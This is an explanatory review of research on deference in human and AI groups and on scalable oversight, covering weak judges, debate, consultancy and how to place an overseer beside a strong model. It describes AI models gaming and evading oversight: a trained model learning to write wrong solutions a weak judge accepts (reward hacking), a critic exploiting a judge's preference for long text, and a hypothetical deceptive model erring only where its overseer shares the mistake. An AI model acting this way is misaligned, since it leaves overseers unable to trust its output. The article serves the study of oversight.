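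The stronger partner was right in about 70% of disagreements but adopted the weaker partner's answer more than 40% of the time. The weaker partner adopted the stronger one's answer only about half the time. Each was equally likely to decide, so the pair went with the weaker partner's answer in roughly 45% of disagreements.

Medical Xpress treats 30% as the rate at which the stronger partner should have given way. That is correct only if the stronger partner can tell which 30% of disagreements the weaker partner is right about. Without any such clue, the stronger partner should never give way, because always keeping their own answer would make them right in 70% of disagreements, and giving way in a random 40% would lower that to 54%.

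The bias persisted when the experimenters showed partners how well each was doing, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when they paid for correct answers. They found no significant differences between the three countries. But all the participants were men doing one visual task, so the press release's description of the bias as universal is a stretch.

Bahador Bahrami, the study's senior author, suggests that stronger partners may not want sole responsibility for a mistake or may not want to exclude the other person. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that treating everyone as equal may avoid conflict. The experiment didn't test any of these motives.

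Whether people do better by standing their ground depends on who does so. In *Testosterone disrupts human collaboration by increasing egocentric choices*, people who had to announce the pair's decision chose their own answer 1.26 times as often as their partner's after a placebo and 1.61 times as often after testosterone. Stronger and weaker partners changed by similar amounts, and pairs gained less from working together. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* reports hints of a more useful change after oxytocin, with stronger partners deferring less and weaker ones more, but only in an exploratory analysis of a roughly ten-minute window.

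### Dominance, talking and persistence

In larger groups, people also have to judge who is competent, and they often judge by how someone behaves. In one of the two studies in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, Anderson and Kilduff (2009) had groups compete against each other to solve mathematics problems. Members with dominant personalities seemed more competent to the others, even after the researchers controlled for actual ability.

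Dominant members mostly offered more answers. Anderson, quoted in Management Issues' *survival of the loudest*, said the most dominant quarter of people gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, although both quarters were equally competent. This mattered because the group's final answer was the first one anybody suggested on 94% of the problems.

Speaking time similarly affects who becomes a leader. *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) studied 33 groups of students who planned and played a computer simulation together and then named the members they saw as leaders. People who talked more received more votes, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. Men also received about one more vote than women on average, according to the World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be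 considered leaders* (2021).

*Signaling with babble?*, a 2025 follow-up by Andrew Loignon and others, found the same link between speaking time and leadership in a different exercise, a simulated climb of Mount Everest by 38 teams with more than 190 members in total. Causation might partly run the other way, as Silicon Canals points out, because groups direct questions to people they already respect and wait for their replies. MacLaren and colleagues used a statistical method meant to deal with this, but it can't account for everything that happens in a live conversation. Winning a leadership vote is also different from getting the group to adopt a wrong answer, and neither study shows that talkative people made their groups less accurate.

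A minority can also gain influence through persistence, though the classic experiment on this found a small effect. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) showed 36 blue slides to groups of six people, two of whom were actors, and asked them to name the colour aloud. When the actors called every slide green, the other four answered "green" 8.4% of the time. When the actors called only two thirds of the slides green, the figure was 1.3%.

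A persistent minority can have much more influence when there is no right answer. In human versions of the naming game, a minority that refuses to change can overturn an established convention once it makes up about a quarter of the population. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on human and AI groups, reports that populations of language models behave almost identically.

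### Do human teams reach their expert's level?

Pappu and colleagues write that human teams reliably perform as well as their expert once they know who the expert is, whereas AI teams compromise. For the claim about human teams, they cite Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002), *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance*, and two papers by Yetton and Bottger from the early 1980s.

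"Reliably" is too strong. Pappu and colleagues themselves say that human teams match or beat their best member when they can identify the expert and the expert can demonstrate that an answer is right. The second condition is demanding. According to Koriat's summary of earlier work by Laughlin and Ellis, the person with the solution has to understand it and be able and willing to explain it, and the others need to know enough to recognise it as correct.

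Teams can fail when those conditions are not met. The pairs in the experiment by Mahmoodi and colleagues knew exactly how well each partner was doing and still gave the weaker one too much weight. Neither partner could show the other where a target had been after it vanished. However, the stronger partner was right in only 70% of disagreements, which is a much weaker reason to defer than being told that someone has an official answer. Bahrami and colleagues write that earlier research generally found that groups rarely outperform their best members, but they also cite work in which the most competent member dominates once the group gets clear feedback about the truth.

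Comparing human and AI teams is also difficult because Pappu and colleagues tested no human teams. They borrowed exercises from psychology but gave one agent the official reasoning. In an ordinary human group doing a ranking exercise, the best member is the person who ranks the items most accurately. That person still makes mistakes, so compromising with the others can improve the answer. Suppose an item belongs in 8th place, the best member puts it 10th and the others put it 5th. Meeting halfway gives 7.5, which reduces the error from 2 places to half a place. If the best member has the official answer, meeting halfway gives 6.5, which raises the error from 0 to 1.5 places. A human team and an AI team could therefore compromise equally often, and only the AI team would do worse than its expert.

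A fair test would give human teams the same exercises, with one named member holding the same official reasoning. Human teams may well do better, since copying a person who has the answers is not difficult. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that people can use a known expert well on problems where the expert can prove the answer, while small models from 2024 often failed to use one on ranking exercises.

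### Where AI groups match people, and where they don't

Small human groups most closely match AI collectives in how often a stronger member gives way when the answer is hard to check. In the MuSiQue experiment by Nilayam and colleagues, Gemma was the stronger model. In cases where only Gemma or Qwen started out right, Gemma was right about two thirds of the time and gave way 36% of the time. In the experiment by Mahmoodi and colleagues, the stronger human partners were right in 70% of disagreements and gave way in just over 40%.

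Weaker people and weaker agents behave less alike. Weaker people adopted their partner's answer only slightly more often than stronger people did, whereas Nilayam and colleagues found that weaker agents were two to five times as likely as stronger ones to accept a correction in mathematics. Weaker models may be more deferential than weaker people, or the difference may come from the task, since agents can check a calculation but people can't look again at a target that has disappeared. No experiment has compared people and models on the same disagreements.

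More confident members tend to have more influence in both human groups and AI collectives, but perhaps for different reasons. People seem to take a partner's confidence as a sign that the partner is right. Confident AI agents may have more influence mainly because they keep their own answers, since claiming certainty usually makes them less persuasive. In both kinds of group, members' confidence levels also become more similar. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes this as a way for human partners to negotiate how much influence each will have. In AI debates, all the agents often end up reporting the same confidence score.

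Dominance and talking time have a much weaker parallel among AI agents. People gain influence by answering more often and taking the floor, but most debate programs prevent this by limiting each agent to one message per round. An agent can write a longer message, though this made little difference on exam questions. The advantage of speaking first does carry over. Human groups nearly always kept the first answer anyone suggested, and in Xu and colleagues' study, the stronger agents won far more disagreements when they opened the discussion.

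Stubborn minorities also have similar effects in human groups and AI collectives. Two actors who called every blue slide green changed few of the other participants' answers, and a lone weaker agent that defended a wrong answer in every round hardly affected stronger agents in mathematics. Both kinds of minority have more influence when no answer is objectively correct, as in the naming game.

Shared mistakes are likely to be a bigger problem for AI groups than for human ones. When Koriat asked the same people the same questions a week apart, their two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.02 between two different people. A group of copies of one model is more like one person answering repeatedly than like several people. Hemmatian and colleagues note that anyone can clone an agent many times, which has no equivalent in human groups, and that a few near-identical agents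 can remove a network's diversity unnoticed. But they also report that groups of language models tend to converge on accurate answers where people would stay divided, because the models lean towards correct information unless experimenters give them a confirmation bias.

Human and model groups may produce similar results for different reasons. Bahrami's explanations for equal weighting involve responsibility and the fear of leaving someone out, but a model could weight opinions equally without any such motive. Hu and Qu's no-speaker test showed that much of the yielding in small models occurs even without a partner. Models also learn from human writing, in which people defer and compromise, and may reproduce this behavior without the causes behind it in people.

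Some apparent deference might just be second thoughts. GPT-4o often changed its answer when it was only asked to think again, and people change their minds too. In the geography experiment, partners who had separately given the same answer reversed it about 10% of the time when they later discussed the question. Since the target-spotting task has only two possible answers, the 40% figure for stronger partners could include some changes of mind unrelated to respect for the weaker partner.

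People still showed the bias when real money was at stake. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff for correct answers didn't make them keep those answers either, though a sentence in a prompt is very different from being paid.

Other remedies may not transfer to AI agents. A fixed confidence scale kept human pairs from doing worse when one partner was much weaker. It would probably help small language models less, because they state similarly high confidence whether they are weak or strong.

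## Can a weak judge resist a strong model's arguments?

When a weaker model checks a stronger one's work, the stronger model's influence is the more worrying, because it may persuade its overseer (the model that judges, questions or approves its work) to accept a mistake. Weak judges often accept wrong answers that come with plausible arguments. Many do better when a second strong model criticises the first one's answer and they check the criticism themselves, but some do no better and a few do worse.

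### Why use a weak overseer?

One reason to use a weak judge is that it is cheaper to run. An overseer may have to read everything another model produces, and a small model can be good enough for simple checks. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on judging whether answers were correct. The best of them, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best jury of three small models reached 89.61% but used about three times the computation.

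Another reason is that developers may trust an older, weaker model more. They may have used it long enough to know its faults, while a new model may have faults that nobody has found yet.

There may also be no stronger judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. People face this problem whenever they supervise an AI system that is better than they are at the task, and researchers often use weak models to stand in for those people.

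### How debate could help

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a kind of debate in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In multi-agent debate, by contrast, the agents that argue also decide the outcome.

The proposal assumes that checking one objection is easier than solving the whole problem. In the party venues example, a judge that couldn't set up the equation could still check whether the first venue charges $5 a guest for food. The proposal also assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. If both hold, the best way to win is to argue for the truth.

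Researchers usually compare debate against two baselines. In one, the judge answers alone. In the other, called consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer unopposed.

### The first tests

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created a gap between the debaters and the judge by letting only the debaters read the science-fiction stories that the questions were about. The stories were typically around 7,000 tokens long. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

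| Judge | Alone | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The experimenters also made the strong models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates, where each model faced an equally persuasive opponent, but less accurate with a consultant, which had no opponent.

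However, GPT-4-Turbo served as both debater and judge, and the judges' only disadvantage was not having the story. The experiment therefore didn't show whether debate helps a judge that reasons less well than the debaters.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and college exams. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. When only the debaters could read an article, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate than it was alone. On text questions where everyone had the same information, GPT-3.5 gained slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate after a debate than alone. Much of the benefit that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have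 come from the quotations.

Kenton and colleagues also examined 12 logic debates that their best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. The judge failed to use a correct argument, which is a different problem from being too easy to persuade.

### Debate with newer models

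In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or abstract puzzles. A critic running on the same model then agreed or disagreed with the solution and explained why. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend a view it considered wrong. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The experimenters compared its verdicts with those it gave when the strong model explained its solution without a critic.

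The table shows the change in the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and wrong ones. The last column shows the share of correct debate verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking. The percentages in brackets are the shares of problems each model solved alone.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 98% |
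| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 53% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 | 31% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 | 100% |

The two widest capability gaps produced some of the largest gains, so the size of the gap doesn't explain these results. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in no more than 31% when it had one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. There were only five pairs, and in each the two conditions either both held or both failed, so it is hard to say which matters more.

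A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds changed at most 6% of verdicts. The judges that improved scored within 3 points of the critic, so they may have partly adopted its verdicts. No critic in the experiment was trying to mislead them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about AI judges. In their experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known technologies, one defending a true statement and the other a false one.

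| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma ended up no better than chance. This fits the earlier result for Gemma 7B and suggests that a strong model's arguments can overwhelm a very small judge.

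The contrast between people and the larger models is less convincing, because people had much more room to improve. About half started with a false belief about the technology. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false beliefs in equal numbers, the models also started near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7, while the other three large models changed by less than 2. Even after the debate, people were less accurate than every judge in the table except Gemma.

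Other studies have also produced conflicting results on whether people make better judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% of COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) had some debaters use arguments designed to exploit human biases. Judges sided with the debater using those arguments in 62% of the 196 such trials where they explained their decisions in writing.

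The weakest judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models worked through their disagreement step by step until they agreed, and the judge checked the result. The weakest judges scored 6.3% higher on average than with debate, while stronger judges scored about 3% lower. The comparison used only one pair of strong models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation also removes some protection, because if the two models agree on a mistake, neither will point it out to the judge.

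Using several weak judges doesn't reliably help either. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three. In seven-judge panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer 17% of the time when they were right and 9% of the time when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they switched 11% of the time when they were right and 28% when they were wrong, so discussion in those panels favoured the correct answer.

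### Oversight and the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent. They rate each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is *E*ₒ and the opponent's is *E*ₛ, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₛ − *E*ₒ)/400)).

When the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 36% of the time when it is 100 points behind and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

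These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues model how that skill depends on general ability, which they take from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. In their model, an AI below some level of general ability can't play the game properly, so its skill stays at a minimum. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until the AI plays as well as possible, then levels off.

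The slope of that line can differ between judge and debater. In debates about common misconceptions, the judge's skill rose with its general ability, while the debaters' skill hardly changed. This is encouraging because a better judge doesn't necessarily face more dangerous debaters. But a more capable judge may simply know more of the answers, so the rise in skill doesn't show that it evaluates arguments better.

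Engels and colleagues also consider nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Suppose the strongest model is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it in game skill, and that skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability. In a direct contest, the overseer wins 15% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each overseer is only 50 points behind its opponent and wins 43% of the time. Both have to win, so the chance of success is about 18% (0.43²). With two models in between, the chance of success drops to 16%, because the extra step adds another chance to fail.

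For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best number of steps gives an estimated success rate of 51.7% in debate and between 9% and 14% in the three other games tested. A judge that picked a side at random would win half of its debates, so 51.7% is a poor result. The estimate is also uncertain, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, which puts a gap of 400 outside the data, and the study used only 20 questions from each collection. Elasky and colleagues found that their judges' gains depended on more than the size of the gap, which is another reason for caution.

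### A confident falsehood against a calm truth

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna studied how a judge responds to tone. For each TruthfulQA question, one agent explained the right answer neutrally while another defended a wrong one in confident, emotional language. When asked whether sharks get cancer, for example, the second agent insisted that their unique immune system prevents it. Neither agent could reply to the other. A judge then chose an answer and rated its confidence.

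The experimenters tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They counted how often the judge chose the falsehood and also weighted each decision by the judge's confidence:

weighted error = total confidence in wrong choices / total confidence in all choices.

Suppose a judge answers 10 questions, getting 3 wrong with a confidence of 0.9 and 7 right with a confidence of 0.5. Its error rate is 30%, but its error weighted by confidence is 2.7/6.2, or 44%. A high weighted error is a warning for any system that trusts a judge more when it sounds sure.

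All five models sometimes chose the falsehood, often with high confidence. Most had a higher weighted error on ordinary questions than on those written to be tricky.

This is weaker evidence about strong persuaders than it may appear, because the same model played both agents and the judge. The forceful agent was also always wrong, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from the appeal of a popular misconception. A fair test would include forceful arguments for true answers and calm arguments for false ones, and would record the judge's answers before it read either argument.

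### Is an easily persuaded judge useless?

A useful judge has to accept correct arguments that it couldn't have produced, and accept them more often than incorrect ones. If a strong model can persuade the judge of anything, the judge's approval is no evidence that an argument is correct. But a judge that never changes its mind is no more accurate than it would be alone, and the point of consulting a stronger model is to learn things the judge couldn't have worked out.

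A judge can have high overall accuracy and still fail to resist a strong model's wrong arguments. Kenton and colleagues let a consultant choose which answer to defend, and on text questions without an article it chose correctly 84% of the time. The judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. A judge that always agreed with such a consultant would be 84% accurate without catching any of its mistakes.

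Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separate a judge's willingness to accept answers from its ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. They asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. With a plain explanation, the judges rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of right answers, down from 23.3%. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain explanations.

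Whether this makes a judge worse depends on how often the strong model is right and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the strong model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and the judge behaves like the average judge in the study.

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 210 | 113 |
| Wrong answers caught | 42 | 30 |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 7.7% | 8.2% |

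With explanations, the judge makes about 84 fewer mistakes but approves about 13 more wrong answers. The explanations are worthwhile only if approving a wrong answer is less than about eight times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be true for homework, but probably not for changes to a bank's software.

Adding a critic can help the judge tell right solutions from wrong ones. In the three pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of right ones. In earlier experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an opponent also helped judges catch many more of the strong model's mistakes, though they accepted somewhat fewer of its right answers.

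A judge that rarely changes its mind isn't necessarily discerning. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges in legal disputes. The smallest models seemed hard to sway when they read arguments from both sides, but were the easiest to sway when they read only one side. The study suggests they couldn't tell the competing arguments apart and were deciding more or less at random.

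Resistance can also work against the truth, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4. After a debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when Carro and colleagues had instructed it to hold a true belief, but fell from 13% to 8% when they had instructed it to hold a false one. A lone consultant moved it more in both cases, from 92% to 75% with the true belief and from 11% to 21% with the false one. Some of this resistance may be obedience to the instruction.

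Uncertain judges have the most to learn from a strong model, but they may also be the easiest to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models persuaded people who had little confidence in their initial answers equally well of true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Having an opponent argue the other side may help uncertain judges. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, people with low initial confidence gained about 4 points more than confident people, though this difference could be due to chance.

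Training could also make a judge more selective, as the balanced training of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did for agents in a discussion.

### When training targets the judge

Most of these experiments use models that were not trained against the judge. If developers use the judge's verdicts to train the strong model, it can learn which mistakes the judge overlooks.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of votes in favour became the model's reward. The experimenters used the correct answers only to measure progress.

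Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic earned whatever share of the votes the solution lost. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the right answers themselves gave 77.3%. The model learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

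Debate worked only after the experimenters limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain complicated errors.

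## How should a weak overseer be placed beside a strong model?

A weak overseer is probably most useful when it records its own answer before it sees the strong model's, and then passes every disagreement to a checker more reliable than either of them. If the two discuss the case first, they tend to settle disagreements that would have exposed a mistake. But this arrangement needs a good checker, and it misses any mistake that both models make.

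### Three roles in one example

An overseer can discuss each case with the strong model, settle their disagreements itself, or only report them to a checker, such as a human expert or a program that runs tests. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the strong model is right 90% of the time, the overseer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong |
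|---|---|---|
| Strong model right | 63% | 27% |
| Strong model wrong | 7% | 3% |

The weak overseer and the strong model disagree on 34% of cases, and the strong model is right in 79% of those (27/34). The table below compares several ways to handle these disagreements.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The overseer's answer always wins | 70% |
| The two discuss, and the overseer wins 41% of disagreements | 82% |
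| Discussion settles 70% of disagreements, and a checker settles the rest | 86% |
| The strong model's answer always wins | 90% |
| A checker settles every disagreement | 95% |

The 41% is roughly the share that two weaker agents won in Xu and colleagues' experiments when the stronger agent spoke last. If the overseer wins that share whether or not it is right, accuracy is 0.63 + 0.59 × 0.27 + 0.41 × 0.07, or about 82%. Adding the overseer therefore lowers accuracy by 8 points.

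The checker in the example is right 95% of the time, so sending it every disagreement gives an accuracy of 0.63 + 0.95 × 0.34, or about 95%. This is at least as accurate as having it examine every case, and it examines only a third of them.

Discussing first loses much of that benefit. If discussion settles 70% of disagreements at the same 41% win rate, accuracy drops to about 86%. Even if the overseer always gave way, accuracy would reach only 92%, because most of the strong model's mistakes that the overseer noticed would never reach the checker. Discussing first is worthwhile only if it settles disagreements correctly more than 95% of the time.

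When the overseer and the strong model disagree, the strong model is right 27 times for every 7 times the overseer is right. An overseer that settles disagreements itself will therefore beat the strong model alone only if it is at least 3.9 times as likely to insist on its answer when it is right as when it is wrong.

These figures are only illustrative. In particular, a real checker may do worse on disputed cases, since those tend to be harder.

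### Shared mistakes and deliberate ones

Real models' errors are not independent. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, derives a formula for the share of cases in which the weaker model is right and the stronger one wrong:

rescue share = *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − φ),

where *p* is the stronger model's accuracy and *q* the weaker one's. The correlation φ is 0 if their errors are independent, and 1 if the weaker model is right only where the stronger one is too. In the example, φ is 0 and the rescue share is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%.

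Ali tested ten open-weight models on 3,000 graduate-level questions and found that φ ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across the 45 possible pairs. With a φ of 0.5, the rescue share in the example halves to 3.5%, and sending every disagreement to the checker gives 92% accuracy instead of 95%. With a φ of 0.75, accuracy falls to 91%, hardly more than the strong model alone, because both models are wrong on about 8% of cases and none of these reach the checker.

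With more than two options, two wrong models can still disagree and trigger a check. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are also more similar between models that share a developer or base architecture. An overseer from a different developer should therefore catch more of the strong model's mistakes. However, the best overseer available from another developer may be less accurate, and so raise more false alarms, or be less familiar to the people relying on it.

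A deceptive strong model could give wrong answers only where it expects the overseer to make the same mistake. If the overseer shared all of the strong model's errors, which make up 10% of cases, none would reach the checker and accuracy would be 89%. The two models would agree on 80% of cases, and one in eight of those shared answers would be wrong. Checking 40 of the agreed cases at random would reveal about five mistakes, so spot checks are a useful addition, though they take more of the checker's time.

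Discussion gives a deceptive model a second chance to mislead the overseer, because the model can talk the overseer out of a correct objection. In experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, a capable agent similarly misled its weaker partners by defending wrong answers.

### How discussion removes disagreement

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) measured how quickly disagreements disappear. Seven judge models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, decided whether 600 short programs were correct. They first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts, anonymized and with up to 400 characters of reasoning each, then voted again. Running the programs on a full set of tests showed which verdicts were right.

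All seven judges gave readable verdicts in every round for 291 programs. On these, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion and to 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

Discussion hid the panel's mistakes without making the panel less accurate. Before discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and no judge dissented on any of them.

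Shu also replaced each judge's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Before discussion, this changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, always for the better. After discussion, it never changed a decision. One vote can overturn only a 4–3 split, and these had dropped from ten to two after the first round. The effect was small even before discussion, as the 8 changes came from just two programs.

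In the first round of discussion, 96.3% of the judges' verdict changes were towards the majority verdict of the other six judges. Conformity could explain this, but so could judges correcting their own mistakes, because the majority was usually right. Shu therefore ran several controls, which had 280 programs in common.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First vote) | 43.2% |
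| Only a request to take a second look | 83.6% |
| Invented votes with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| The real votes without reasons | 89.6% |
| The real votes with reasons | 93.9% |

About four fifths of the increase occurred without any peers, and the other judges' reasons added only 4.3 points. Most of the agreement therefore had little to do with persuasion.

The invented votes had no connection to the program, yet 89.5% of changed verdicts moved towards the invented majority. This is weaker evidence that judges follow whatever votes they see than Shu takes it to be, because each invented vote had an 82% chance of being "correct". Apart from ties, about 99% of the invented majorities would therefore have been "correct". If judges tend to change "incorrect" to "correct" on a second look, most changes would match the invented majority even if the judges ignored it. Making half the invented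 votes "incorrect" would test this better.

The results also come mostly from easy programs. Of the programs Shu had to drop after the first round of discussion, 31% had started with a 4–3 split, compared with 4% of those that remained. One judge was involved in most of the unreadable verdicts, but excluding that judge gave nearly the same pattern.

One round of discussion removed about 92% of the splits in a panel of seven. A weak overseer paired with a strong model may behave differently, but if discussion removed the same share of disagreements in the example, instead of 70%, accuracy would fall from 86% to 83%.

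Developers should save each model's first answer and use those answers to decide what to check before asking either model to think again. For a short question, this requires one extra call to the overseer. A weak overseer may be unable to write a large program, but it could instead write tests for the program before reading the strong model's code.

A saved first answer can also preserve information that the final answer hides. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal representations of small models that had switched to a majority's answer on two-step factual questions, such as naming the capital of the country where a composer was born. The models often still represented their original intermediate fact (in this example, the country) while stating the majority's answer. This doesn't show that they still believed it, and only 3% to 9% of the questions were suitable for testing each model.

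### Letting the overseer decide

A weak overseer assigned to settle disagreements between strong models may decide very few of them itself. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, weak judges were right 62.1% of the time when two strong models worked together on a disagreement, compared with 49.2% when the models debated. But the models that worked together nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases.

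The test included only questions that exactly one of the two strong models had answered correctly. Always choosing the more accurate model's answer would have scored 64.6% without any discussion or judge, but this requires knowing which model is more accurate. Cooperation and debate are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, according to the study.

A more active judge can lower accuracy. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports debates among three models from different vendors on 1,754 questions. On 686 of them, the agents ended split two to one, and the lone agent was right 25.5% of the time. A language model then read each of these debates and decided whether to overturn the majority. According to Shu, only 42.7% of its changes were right, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

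A small statistical classifier did better, with 81.2% of its changes right. It used 22 features of the debate, such as whether the lone agent had kept its answer throughout, and overturned the majority only when its confidence was fairly high. An overseer needs this kind of selectivity to settle disagreements. However, the classifier has to be trained on questions with known answers. The experimenters also chose its confidence threshold separately for each set of questions to maximise the gain on that set, which may have inflated the result.

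### Raising an alarm without giving an answer

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested an overseer that can't argue for an answer. A small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, starts each task in OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software. It hands the harder tasks to Claude Opus 5 and from then on only watches.

At every third step, the small model works out what it would do next. The system compares the small model's internal activity with records of that model's past successes and failures. If the activity looks more like a failure, the system discards the action Opus was about to take and prompts Opus to reassess its progress with more effort. The system doesn't show Opus what the small model would have done, so the small model can trigger a reassessment but can't steer Opus towards a particular action.

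The alarm went off in 31 tasks. Opus completed 20 of them (64.5%) with the small model watching and 15 (48.4%) without it. But the success rate was also 5 points higher on tasks that Opus took over where no alarm went off (74.5% compared with 69.3%), so part of the difference may be chance variation between runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of the alarms.

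Watching adds less than one cent to an average cost of about 41 cents per task. However, the strong model still checks its own work, which may help with honest mistakes but offers no protection against a model that makes mistakes on purpose.

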